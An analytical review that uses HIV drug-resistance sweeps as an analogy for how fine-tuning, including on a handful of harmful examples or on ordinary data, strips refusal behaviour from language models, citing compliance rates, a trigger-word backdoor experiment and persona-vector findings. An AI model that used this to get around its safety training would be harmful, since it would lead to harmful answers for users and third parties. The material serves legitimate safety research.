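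Pennings, Kryazhimskiy and Wakeley (2013), in *Loss and Recovery of Genetic Diversity in Adapting Populations of HIV*, found a convenient way to recognise some soft sweeps. The mutation K103N protects the virus from a class of drugs that includes nevirapine, and either of two changes to a single genetic letter can produce it. If a patient's virus population contains both versions, the mutation must have arisen at least twice. They selected 30 of the 118 patients in an earlier study, all of whom had a resistance mutation that took over during treatment. In 17 of the 30, that mutation was K103N alone, and seven of those 17 patients had both versions. Genetic diversity fell by a median of 15% in those seven, compared with 71% in the ten patients with one version, so at least some of the ten had probably had hard sweeps.

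A soft sweep doesn't show that resistance existed before treatment, because the separate mutations could also have arisen during it. In simulations, Pennings and colleagues found that the expected number of origins was the same in both cases. In the patients, they found no detectable difference in timing between hard and soft sweeps. Some sweeps happened within a month or two of starting treatment, and those probably came from existing variants.

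Sweeps are more informative about how often resistance mutations arise. The more often K103N arises in each generation, the larger the share of sweeps that are soft rather than hard. The mix of soft and hard sweeps in the 17 patients suggests about 0.3 new K103N mutations per generation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Dividing 0.3 by K103N's mutation rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ gives an effective population size of about 150,000, which is 75 times the 2,000 that Pennings assumed in 2012.

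A sweep may become softer or harder after a mutation takes over, so the date of a sample can affect how a biologist classifies the sweep. Williams and Pennings (2020), in *Drug Resistance Evolution in HIV in the Late 1990s*, describe both kinds of change in a set of 118 patients. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, analysed 6,717 virus sequences from patients treated between 1989 and 2013 and found that sweeps were harder under more effective drugs. This would happen if better drugs reduce the number of new resistance mutations.

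### What a larger population does to the 2012 estimates

Putting 150,000 into the 2012 model without changing the mutation rate would be a mistake, because the model's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ covers five resistance mutations, while the sweep estimate uses a much lower rate for K103N alone. The sweeps most directly measure N·μ, the number of new mutants per generation. The table applies the 2012 model's formulas to three cases, keeping the fitness reduction from resistance at 5%.

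| | 2012 values | N raised, same μ | Sweep estimate, K103N only |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| μ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| New mutants per generation | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| Average copies before treatment | 2 | 150 | 6 |
| Risk from standing variation if F is 1.017 | 5.7% | 99% | 16% |
| F needed for the measured 5.8% | 1.017 | 1.0002 | 1.005 |
| P at that F | 3.4% | 0.04% | 1% |

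The middle column is plainly wrong because it predicts resistance from standing variation in nearly every patient. Avoiding this would require a fitness so low that resistant virus would grow by only about 4% in a year. The last column is more reasonable, but K103N alone would still cause almost three times the measured risk if F stayed at 1.017. Matching the data requires six copies before treatment instead of two, each about a third as likely to succeed.

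Using the sweep estimate doesn't change the measured rates of 5.8% and 3.7%, or most of the account of population size during treatment. Treatment has to cut the supply of new mutants about 17-fold to match the later rate, compared with 18-fold in the 2012 model.

The sweep estimate may also be too high for a typical patient, because it includes only patients in whom resistance took over, and patients with large virus populations are more likely to be in that group. Pennings and colleagues assumed that all patients had the same effective population size, but acknowledged that this was almost certainly untrue. They also argue that no single number can describe every aspect of a virus population's evolution. Estimates based on harmless mutations are near 1,000, partly because such diversity takes a long time to recover after a sweep. The effective population size is larger for a strongly beneficial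 mutation, because it can succeed even in a particle with other, slightly harmful mutations.

### Resistance after years of successful treatment

Standing variation can explain a burst of resistance at the start of treatment, but some patients develop resistance much later. In *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*, Feder, Harper and colleagues reanalysed the records of 2,692 patients in British Columbia who had started three-drug therapy between 1996 and 2005. Among patients who had not yet developed resistance, the yearly risk was highest in the first year, then declined slowly, and was still above zero after five or more years. In a separate trial they discuss, 79 of 327 patients developed resistance within two years, about half of them in the second year.

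Feder and colleagues tested two possible reasons, each in a simulation of 1,500 patients. In the first simulation, patients missed doses, and drug levels fell at different speeds. Resistance appeared mainly in the first year, and 95.3% of the patients who got through that year without it kept the virus suppressed for all ten years. In the second, the drugs reached some parts of the body poorly. Resistance kept appearing for years, but only to lamivudine, one of the three drugs simulated.

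A high early rate of resistance needs careful interpretation because it can result from differences in the size of patients' virus populations. In the second simulation, the yearly risk declined because patients with larger populations developed resistance sooner. When Feder and colleagues made the populations more similar in size, the risk stayed roughly constant.

Some late resistance may come from the dormant reservoir instead of new mutations, and Pennings proposes a way to test this. Mutations that are very harmful to the virus without drugs are rare before treatment, so they should also be rare in the reservoir. Late resistance from the reservoir should therefore involve the same mix of mutations as early resistance. If late resistance instead comes from virus that is still replicating, these harmful mutations should make up a larger share of late cases than of early ones.

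The same mutations often recur in different patients, but this can happen even when the mutations weren't present before treatment. In the trial of 327 patients, all 35 who had resistance to just one drug were resistant to lamivudine. The most common lamivudine mutation, M184V, reduces the virus's fitness so much that Feder and colleagues consider it unlikely to have been present before treatment. It probably recurred because treatment selected for it most strongly. The evidence for existing variants is better for nevirapine resistance, which nearly always involves K103N or Y181C, because sensitive tests have found both mutations in untreated patients. Y181C is the more common of the two before treatment, but K103N is more likely to become established during three-drug therapy, so starting frequency alone doesn't determine which variant spreads.

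### Four signatures of an existing variant

Four patterns would therefore count as evidence that a variant existed before conditions changed, although each can mislead on its own:

- There is an early excess. The variant takes over more often soon after the change than later, and the excess is greatest in populations where tests had already found it. Without such tests, differences in risk between populations could explain the same pattern.
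- The outcome depends on the starting frequency. Populations with more copies beforehand adapt more often, and reducing the number of copies before the change makes adaptation less likely.
- Replicates vary widely. They must have separate histories before the change, because samples from one culture vary little even when the variant already exists. The same caution applies to repeated fine-tuning runs that all start from one model.
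- The same variants recur, and sensitive tests can find them beforehand. Recurrence without such tests may only mean that the new conditions strongly favour one mutation whenever it arises.

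## How much refusal is lost when a model is fine-tuned

Selection would have to work differently for harmful and ordinary training data. Examples of harmful answers favour harmful compliance directly, much as a drug favours resistant virus. Ordinary examples, such as maths problems or recipes, contain no harmful answers to favour. If refusals still disappear after training on them, selection can explain the loss only if harmful compliance goes along with something else the examples favour, perhaps a general readiness to answer. The amount of refusal lost also differs greatly between harmful and ordinary data, so an average over both would mean little.

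### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues tested both kinds of data, plus ten examples in between, which they wrote to make the model more obedient but which contained nothing openly harmful. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

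| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. After fine-tuning on only ten openly harmful examples, the rate still reached 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% for Llama-2.

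Before it was fine-tuned on harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to six of the 330 requests (1.8%). In that sense, fine-tuning made an existing behaviour more common. But those six answers don't show whether the model could already have given harmful answers to the nearly 300 other requests that it answered after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened some refusals more than others. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the most affected in both models and with every ordinary dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training may have covered these categories less thoroughly, or that the text used to train the base models was uneven. As with HIV, this recurring pattern would be evidence that the behaviour already existed only if sensitive tests had also found it before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues took only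 the most probable answer to each request, which could miss less probable harmful answers.

### Newer models

Openly harmful data has much the same effect on newer models. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models from four families on 100 harmful examples, three times each. Every model refused at least 91% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and at most 6% afterwards.

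Studies disagree widely on how much refusal is lost when a model is fine-tuned on ordinary data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest losses in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 100 ordinary instructions, starting from the developer's release of each model and from two versions of each that they had given extra refusal training. The share of requests that got harmful answers rose from 0–7% to 60–86%. These figures are averages over only two runs, but the increase is so large that this matters little.

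In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found hardly any lasting loss in the same Llama model. They fine-tuned it on thousands of maths, science or reading questions and kept the version that did best on each task. Before fine-tuning, 5.1% of its answers were unsafe; afterwards, the rate was between 3.6% and 7.8%, depending on the task. Across their models, safety generally got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then improved again. In a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 27% to 8.5% after training on maths.

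Even studies with very similar designs can disagree. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B lost substantial safety after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, though less than after harmful training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with the same method, LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. The share of unsafe answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

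Fraser and colleagues found substantial losses of refusal in two small open models, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave fewer harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning than before. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards to the fine-tuning service. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the training itself affected refusal.

### What predicts the loss under ordinary data

How much refusal a model loses depends heavily on how strongly the training changes its weights. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2 on Dolly. The model failed to refuse 16% of harmful requests after training with one common choice of settings, and under 5% with gentler ones, such as a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step). The models trained more gently followed ordinary instructions about as well. This is some evidence against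 the idea that harmful compliance spreads because it goes along with the skill that the data teach. If it did, models that learned the skill equally well should have lost about the same amount of refusal.

By this standard, Guo and colleagues trained harshly. When they adjusted all the weights of the released Llama model, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, the score barely changed and harmful answers fell from 6% to 2%, although they rose to 45% with 5,000 examples. General damage cannot be the whole explanation, because the released Qwen model lost less than 5 points on MMLU when they adjusted all its weights, and its harmful answers still rose to 64%.

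The same experiment allows a rough check on whether the starting frequency of harmful answers matters, as the frequency of standing variation does in HIV. Before fine-tuning, the released models gave harmful answers to 6% or 7% of requests, while the versions with extra refusal training gave none. If fine-tuning mostly multiplied existing harmful compliance, as a simple version of selection predicts, the versions with extra training should have given fewer harmful answers afterwards. Instead, the versions trained on 256 extra safety examples gave more than the released models, at 86% against 75% for Llama and 72% against 64% for Qwen. With 10,000 safety examples, Llama did better than the released version and Qwen slightly worse. These results mostly contradict the prediction, but they don't refute selection, because the models may have given harmful answers too rarely to be measured before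 fine-tuning, and the extra training may have changed more than the frequency of those answers.

Guo and colleagues also ranked ordinary examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful training. Fine-tuning on the 100 least similar examples still led to harmful answers on more than half of requests, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A direct push towards harmful answers therefore seems to explain some of the loss of refusal, but not most of it.

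The content of the training answers matters too. Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the questions in two ordinary datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It lost far less refusal than it did with the original answers, which suggests that the loss comes from new content and not from the mechanics of training. Unfortunately, selection and creation both predict this. If the answers are a fair sample of what the model already produces, their initial pushes on the weights cancel out on average:

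Σ p(answer) · ∇log p(answer) = ∇ Σ p(answer) = ∇1 = 0.

Here ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest, and the sum is over all possible answers. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so no change to the weights can raise the total.

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity between a model's safety data and its later fine-tuning data matters. They trained versions of the Llama-2 base model that differed only in their 5,000 safety examples, which were either the most or the least similar to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the high-similarity version gave harmful answers to 44.7% of requests and the low-similarity version to 39.7%. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the figures were 39.0% and 35.7%. The paper's headline gap of about 10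 points comes from a run in which they also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

Kim and colleagues found a different pattern among three ordinary datasets. Orca was the most similar to a set of safety data, yet it caused almost no loss of refusal. They add that even Orca's similarity was very low, so it probably doesn't explain the result. Similarity looks like a weak predictor at best, and Hsiung and colleagues' gaps of 3 to 5 points are no larger than the differences that can appear between repeats of the same training run.

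In the same study, a version of the model that never had safety training gave harmful answers to 63% of requests at first and 55% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The versions trained with 5,000 safety examples started at about 7% and rose to between 40% and 45%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore brought them most of the way to the rate of the model without safety training. This fits well with the forgetting explanation, in which new training only weakens the effects of earlier training.

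Fine-tuning can move the boundary between refusing and complying as well as reduce refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues found this shift after training on harmless data in *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026).

### Refusing less and answering harmfully

Many of these figures depend on what the researchers counted. Kim and colleagues, who reported rates of 16% and 5%, counted every answer without a recognised refusal phrase as harmful. But an answer can lack such a phrase and still be harmless, for instance if it changes the subject or warns the user about the law.

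Lee and colleagues compared a detector of refusal phrases with Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The two disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, or about one in ten. In 92% of those disagreements, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful therefore tends to exaggerate harmful compliance.

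Fraser and colleagues measured how toxic models' answers were when they complied with requests for hate speech. As fine-tuning on Dolly went on, a Mistral model complied more often and its answers became more toxic. A small Llama model's compliance seemed to rise similarly, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

A simple refusal rate can also miss harm because it does not capture partial compliance. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on requests about biological research and found that nine partly complied with requests that could serve good or bad ends.

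Fine-tuned models, especially small ones, sometimes stop making sense. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, it often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, and the measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 49%. But a model that answers a harmful request with "C" has stopped refusing without starting to give harmful answers. Similarly, a patient whose original virus disappears has not necessarily developed resistance.

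Fine-tuning can appear to make a model more or less safe depending on the harmful requests in the test. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths, it gave fewer unsafe answers than the original model on one set of harmful requests and more on another. The scoring method can also change the result. For the smallest Llama they trained on Alpaca, compliance rose during training while the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe fell.

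Sampling adds further noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that repeating a prompt with a different random seed changed whether the model refused for 19.4% of prompts at a temperature of 1.0, and for 7.8% at a temperature of zero, which should make answers repeatable. A study that samples one answer per prompt before and after fine-tuning will therefore count some changes that fine-tuning did not cause.

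### Runs that differ only in random seed

Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run on their two open models five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Every run increased harmful compliance, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four passes through Dolly complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another.

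Some of that gap is noise in the test, which used 440 requests. If five identical models each had a 77.5% chance of complying with each request, we would expect a gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest scores. The remaining 4 points may reflect real differences between the runs, but luck probably accounts for part of them too, because this was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length.

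All five runs started from the same model, so they correspond to samples from one culture in Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test rather than to parallel cultures. Low variation between seeds is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning created harmful compliance. Runs on openly harmful data are even less useful for this purpose, because nearly all end with almost no refusals and leave little variation to study.

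A proper equivalent would need many models with separate histories before fine-tuning. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built such a collection to study safety training in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that models sharing a base model failed to refuse nearly the same requests (a correlation of 0.984), while models from separately trained base models agreed less (0.811). Researchers could fine-tune such a collection on ordinary data and compare how much refusal each model loses.

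Even then, a large variance would not show that harmful compliance existed before fine-tuning, although in bacteria it showed that resistance existed before exposure. The original test assumed that exposure would act on each bacterium independently. A model's answers all come from the same weights, so one chance difference during fine-tuning can change hundreds of them at once. This could produce a large variance even if fine-tuning had created the harmful compliance.

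### The argument from few examples

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most of the 330 harmful requests in the test. It is natural to conclude that ten examples could not have created such a broad behaviour, and that the model must therefore have had it already.

The argument is right that most of the knowledge must have come from earlier training. It also shows that a small amount of training could turn a model that refuses harmful requests into one that complies. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples took only five updates to the weights. Qi and colleagues conclude from such results that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

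A behaviour can be too rare to detect by sampling and still take only a few updates to become common. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability p. Training usually changes p by shifting its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero when complying and refusing are equally likely. A model that complies once in a thousand samples has log-odds of −6.9, and one that complies once in a trillion has log-odds of −27.6. If each update adds the same amount, the second model needs only four times as many updates to reach even odds, for example 20 instead of five. Both would seem to learn remarkably fast, but only the first has a latent variant in any useful sense, because nobody could draw enough samples to see the second comply.

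Fine-tuning can also quickly produce behaviour that the model clearly didn't have before. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues used 200 examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse or comply depending on whether a request contained a few arbitrary words. The model had no reason to connect those words with refusal before training, so the examples must have created the link. Refusing and complying both existed already, so a defender of selection could fairly say that the training only connected them to a new cue. But this makes selection a claim about the parts of a behaviour, and almost any new behaviour has some parts that existed before.

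A few examples can also restore refusal. Guo and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals after training on 100 ordinary examples and trained them on ten safety examples, which brought harmful answers back down to 0%. Refusal may well have survived in the damaged models, since they had been refusing shortly before, but rapid learning doesn't prove that a behaviour was already there. The small number of examples needed in each direction shows only that a small change to the weights can switch a model between refusing and complying.

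The argument that the model already had the harmful behaviour is stronger when the fine-tuning data is ordinary, because a hundred ordinary examples contain no harmful answers to copy, while a hundred harmful ones could teach compliance by demonstration. When ordinary examples lead to harmful answers on most requests, the model must be relying heavily on what it learned earlier. Even so, earlier training may have supplied only the knowledge and a habit of answering questions, which produce harmful compliance once refusal weakens. To show that the safety-trained model already complied occasionally, someone would have to sample it many times before fine-tuning and find harmful answers.

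## What would count as a variant, a population and a treatment in a language model

Researchers can count resistant virus particles, but a language model has no such obvious unit to count. Whether harmful compliance was present before fine-tuning therefore depends on what "present" means. It could mean that the model gave harmful answers with some small probability, that part of its output resembled the work of a badly behaved writer, that a mechanism inside it could produce harmful answers, or that a small change to its weights would have made it produce them.

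### Possible answers

Every answer a model could give has a probability, which can serve as its frequency. A particular answer of a few hundred tokens is so improbable that it would almost never appear twice. The variant therefore has to be a class of answers, such as all those that comply with a certain request, and its prevalence is their combined probability. Pennings's HIV model similarly groups variants, counting any of five mutations as resistance.

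Which answers belong to the class depends on who or what grades them. A laboratory can read K103N directly from a virus's genome, whereas the two detectors that Lee and colleagues compared disagreed on about one answer in ten. Prevalence also varies between requests, much as virus populations differ between patients. An average over many requests can be the same for a model that occasionally answers each of them and a model that always answers a few.

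### Parts of a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a larger unit. Let D stand for the probabilities that a model assigns to all possible texts. They write D as a mixture of two components:

D = α·D₋ + (1 − α)·D₊.

D₋ is the ill-behaved component, D₊ is the well-behaved component, and α is the weight of D₋. The components could correspond to different sources of training text, some polite and some toxic.

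The equation alone tells us little, because we can split any D in this way. Wolf and colleagues therefore add two conditions. They assume a rule that scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and they require D₋ to have an average score no higher than a fixed negative number, γ, whatever text comes first. D₋ must also remain distinguishable from D₊. After any number of sentences drawn from D₋, the average of

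log [D₋(next sentence) / D₊(next sentence)]

over further sentences from D₋ must exceed a fixed amount, β.

If a model had such components, selection would have an exact meaning. Fine-tuning would select harmful behaviour if it raised α and left D₋ and D₊ unchanged, and would create harmful behaviour if it changed what D₋ contained. Suppose D₋ always complies with harmful requests and D₊ always refuses. The odds of compliance are then α/(1 − α) multiplied by a number that depends only on the request, so raising α multiplies the odds by the same factor for every request. A factor of 100 would take one request from 0.1% compliance to 9% and another from 10% to 92%. Natural selection between two types works in the same way. If the first type leaves w times as many offspring as the second, each generation multiplies the ratio of the first to the second by w. Researchers could test for selection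 in a model by measuring compliance with many requests before and after fine-tuning and checking whether a single factor fits the change in odds for all of them.

Showing that the components exist is much harder. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no natural way to extract them", so in place of D₋ they used a version of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour. Using a fine-tuned model can't establish that the component existed before fine-tuning. Their experiments suggest that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. These figures are rough and concern behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not harmful compliance. α is also the weight before any prompt, so the prevalence of harmful answers to a particular request could be far higher.

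Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a more recent version of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, in which the components are characters. A base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. This suits harmful examples, because an assistant that answers harmful requests in training probably answers them elsewhere. It is less useful for recipes, which are almost no evidence of whether the character would refuse to help with fraud.

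Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They note that researchers may find it easier to interpret the features a model keeps from its early training than those it learns later, which would make the evidence look too favourable to the account. The model also may not hold complete characters to choose from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that later training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, harmful compliance could be a new combination of existing fragments, and both "selected" and "created" would be partly right. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that many of the traits assistants absorb from human characters are arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. According to the paper, these quirks are unlikely to come from any coherent character in the model's early training,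 so fine-tuning can apparently do more than select existing characters.

### Mechanisms inside the model

A behaviour could also be present as a mechanism that the model rarely uses. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can sometimes find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait, and strengthen the trait by shifting the activations in that direction.

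Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such directions at 17 points in the training of a base model, OLMo-3 7B. To find a direction for "evil", they had the model write about a character who meant harm and about a harmless one, kept the passages that clearly fitted, and subtracted the average activations for the harmless passages from the average for the harmful ones. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it answered neutral questions. The direction appeared within the first 0.22% of training, and directions taken from the base model still made the finished assistant's answers more evil. The early directions only loosely matched the final one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction.

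A mechanism like this can therefore survive all of a model's later training, even if ordinary answers show no sign of it. The HIV reservoir is a reasonable parallel, because a dormant cell can carry a resistant genome without producing any virus. But an experiment that changes the activations directly shows only what the model can be made to do, not that fine-tuning acts through the same mechanism. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) provides evidence of that second kind for emergent misalignment. It compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning and identifies a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controls the misbehaviour.

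Refusals may depend on a different mechanism. A model can comply with a harmful request because it is too obliging, without playing an evil character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider their results consistent with earlier evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. A mechanism is also hard to treat as a variant because it has a strength instead of a number of copies, so strengthening it differs from making a rare type common.

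### Nearby settings of the weights

Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so perhaps the variants are the slightly different models that surround the original. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, explored these surroundings for ordinary skills. They took Qwen2.5 models of various sizes, added small random numbers to all the weights, and tested whether the altered models did better at tasks such as maths. If s is a model's score, θ its original weights and ε the random change, the density of improved models is

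δ(m) = Pr[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

or the chance that a random change raises the score by at least m. They drew ε from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005.

The density rose steadily with the size of the model. Gan and Isola tested 500 altered models on seven tasks and found that most were specialists, which improved on some tasks and got worse on others. In larger experiments, they generated up to 5,000 altered models, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. This method matched or beat standard training methods in most of their tests. For one model, about 19 points of the improvement in maths scores came from putting answers in the required format and about 12 from getting more answers right.

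The researchers create the variation themselves, by adding random numbers to a single model. The procedure then resembles natural selection, with thousands of competing models and a few survivors. Before the numbers are added, the specialists exist only in the sense that a small change to the model would produce them. δ(m) therefore resembles HIV's mutation rate μ more than the number of resistant copies B. A high density means that new variants are easy to make, which favours creation more than selection.

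Gan and Isola also studied useful skills, and their result doesn't carry over to harmful compliance. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the weights of four open safety-trained models and tested them on 80 harmful requests. Small changes left refusals intact, but past a certain size the changes suddenly destroyed them. They call the region of weights where refusals stay intact a "safety basin". In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5 7B unchanged at a noise level of 0.01, twice what Gan and Isola used.

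These results suggest that random changes seldom turn a refusing model into a complying one, but they don't show that such changes are as rare as resistance mutations in HIV. A bound of 90% allows almost one direction in ten to weaken refusal, while in Pennings's model only one copy in 20,000 mutates to resistance. The tests could also miss small effects. Peng and colleagues looked only at each model's most probable answers. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihoods instead of counting successes and failures, they found smooth changes with no flat basin. A model inside the basin may therefore have become more likely to comply without complying in the test.

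Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, either. Chen and colleagues compared three directions in which training had moved Qwen2.5 7B, scaling each to the same length as the random changes. Moving in the direction of the developer's own further training, which used data similar to the original training data, was about as safe as moving in a random one. The direction from training on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, had a narrower safe region. Moving in the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples quickly destroyed refusals, while scores in maths, coding and general knowledge held up.

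### Whether one model can be a population

The main objection to the comparison with HIV is that selection needs a population, and a model is one set of weights. Unlike a patient with a few resistant virus particles, a model contains no rare copy of itself that refuses less than the rest.

A defender of the comparison can reply that the model's answers form a distribution, and that selection requires only a change in their frequencies. The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning, applies to any set of items that each have a frequency before and after a change. The answers also compete, because their probabilities for any request add up to 1. If complying answers become more likely, others must become less likely. This competition is stricter than in HIV, where treatment can shrink the original and resistant populations at the same time.

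A reply is much less like a viral variant when it comes to inheritance. It has no offspring, and it doesn't affect the model further unless someone trains on it. Replies compete with one another, but the weights are passed from one training step to the next, and the same weights serve every request. In HIV, the particles that compete also pass on their mutations, and a particle with K103N passes it only to its own descendants.

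Chance extinction has no clear counterpart in a language model either. A resistant line of virus that dies out can return only if the mutation happens again, but an answer keeps its probability even if nobody samples it.

The comparison with a population works better when one model learns from another's output. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* treats the training examples as the population, so a rare behaviour can disappear if none of the examples contains it. The paper's small sequence-generating networks differed from organisms because they gave some probability to items absent from their training examples, which kept rare variants going for longer and added spurious ones. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is less like inheritance because its examples usually come from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning is closer because it uses the model's own answers.

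Treating the reply as the unit therefore justifies talking about how common harmful replies are and whether training makes them more common, but not using the HIV formulas for establishment, which assume separate lines of descent.

### Fine-tuning as the drug, or safety training as the drug

The comparison so far treats fine-tuning as the drug and harmful compliance as the resistant virus. But safety training could also be the drug, since it came earlier and also favoured some behaviours over others. If so, the original type is the base model's habit of continuing whatever text it receives, including harmful requests, and the resistant type is refusal. Later fine-tuning then resembles stopping treatment, and the loss of refusals resembles reversion, the return of the original type.

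| | Fine-tuning as the drug | Safety training as the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Original type | Refusal | The base model's habit of answering |
| Type the drug favours | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
| When refusals disappear | While the drug is acting | After the drug has stopped |
| What the loss should depend on | How strongly the new data favours harmful answers | How well refusal lasts without further safety training |
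| Where the loss should end | With nearly all requests answered | Near the base model's own rate |

Harmful data fits the first column better. The examples directly favour harmful compliance, and Qi and colleagues measured fully harmful answers to at least 80% of requests after fine-tuning on only 100 examples. The direction that Chen and colleagues measured also suggests a targeted change, since refusals collapsed while other abilities remained. If fine-tuning only returned a model to its earlier behaviour, the model should become no more compliant than the base model, and base models don't necessarily answer every harmful request.

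The effect of fine-tuning on ordinary data fits reversion better than selection, because the data contains no harmful answers to favour. Hsiung and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning brought safety-trained models most of the way to the rate of harmful answers in a version that had never had safety training, which is roughly where reversion should lead.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a general tendency to revert, which they call elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing all its training data. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the base model's training data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data should worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast. But the proof assumes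 that the model trains on all the datasets together. Ordinary fine-tuning no longer uses the base model's data, so the theorem doesn't establish that a fine-tuned model tends to revert.

Ji and colleagues also saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the answers of another. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It fell faster, and to a lower level, in the models trained on more safe examples.

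That second experiment is weak evidence for reversion because the unsafe examples directly favoured harmful answers, as a drug favours resistant virus. The levelling off is also ambiguous, since any safety score falls more slowly as it nears its minimum. Ji and colleagues found that the score initially fell faster in larger models and in models pretrained on more text. This fits their theory, but larger models may simply learn faster from unsafe examples.

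*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because the fine-tuning data were all harmless. The researchers fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in the Dolly dataset. Depending on the run, they chose the examples with the largest gradients (those that pushed the weights to change most), examples with medium gradients, or a random set. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the large-gradient examples, 12.7% with random ones and 5.8% with medium-gradient ones.

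They then measured how far each fine-tuned model's output distribution was from the base model's and from the safety-trained model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Model | Examples | Distance from base model | Distance from safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hardest-pushing | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Medium | 0.18 | 0.17 |
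| Llama 3.1 8B | Hardest-pushing | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium | 0.68 | 0.06 |

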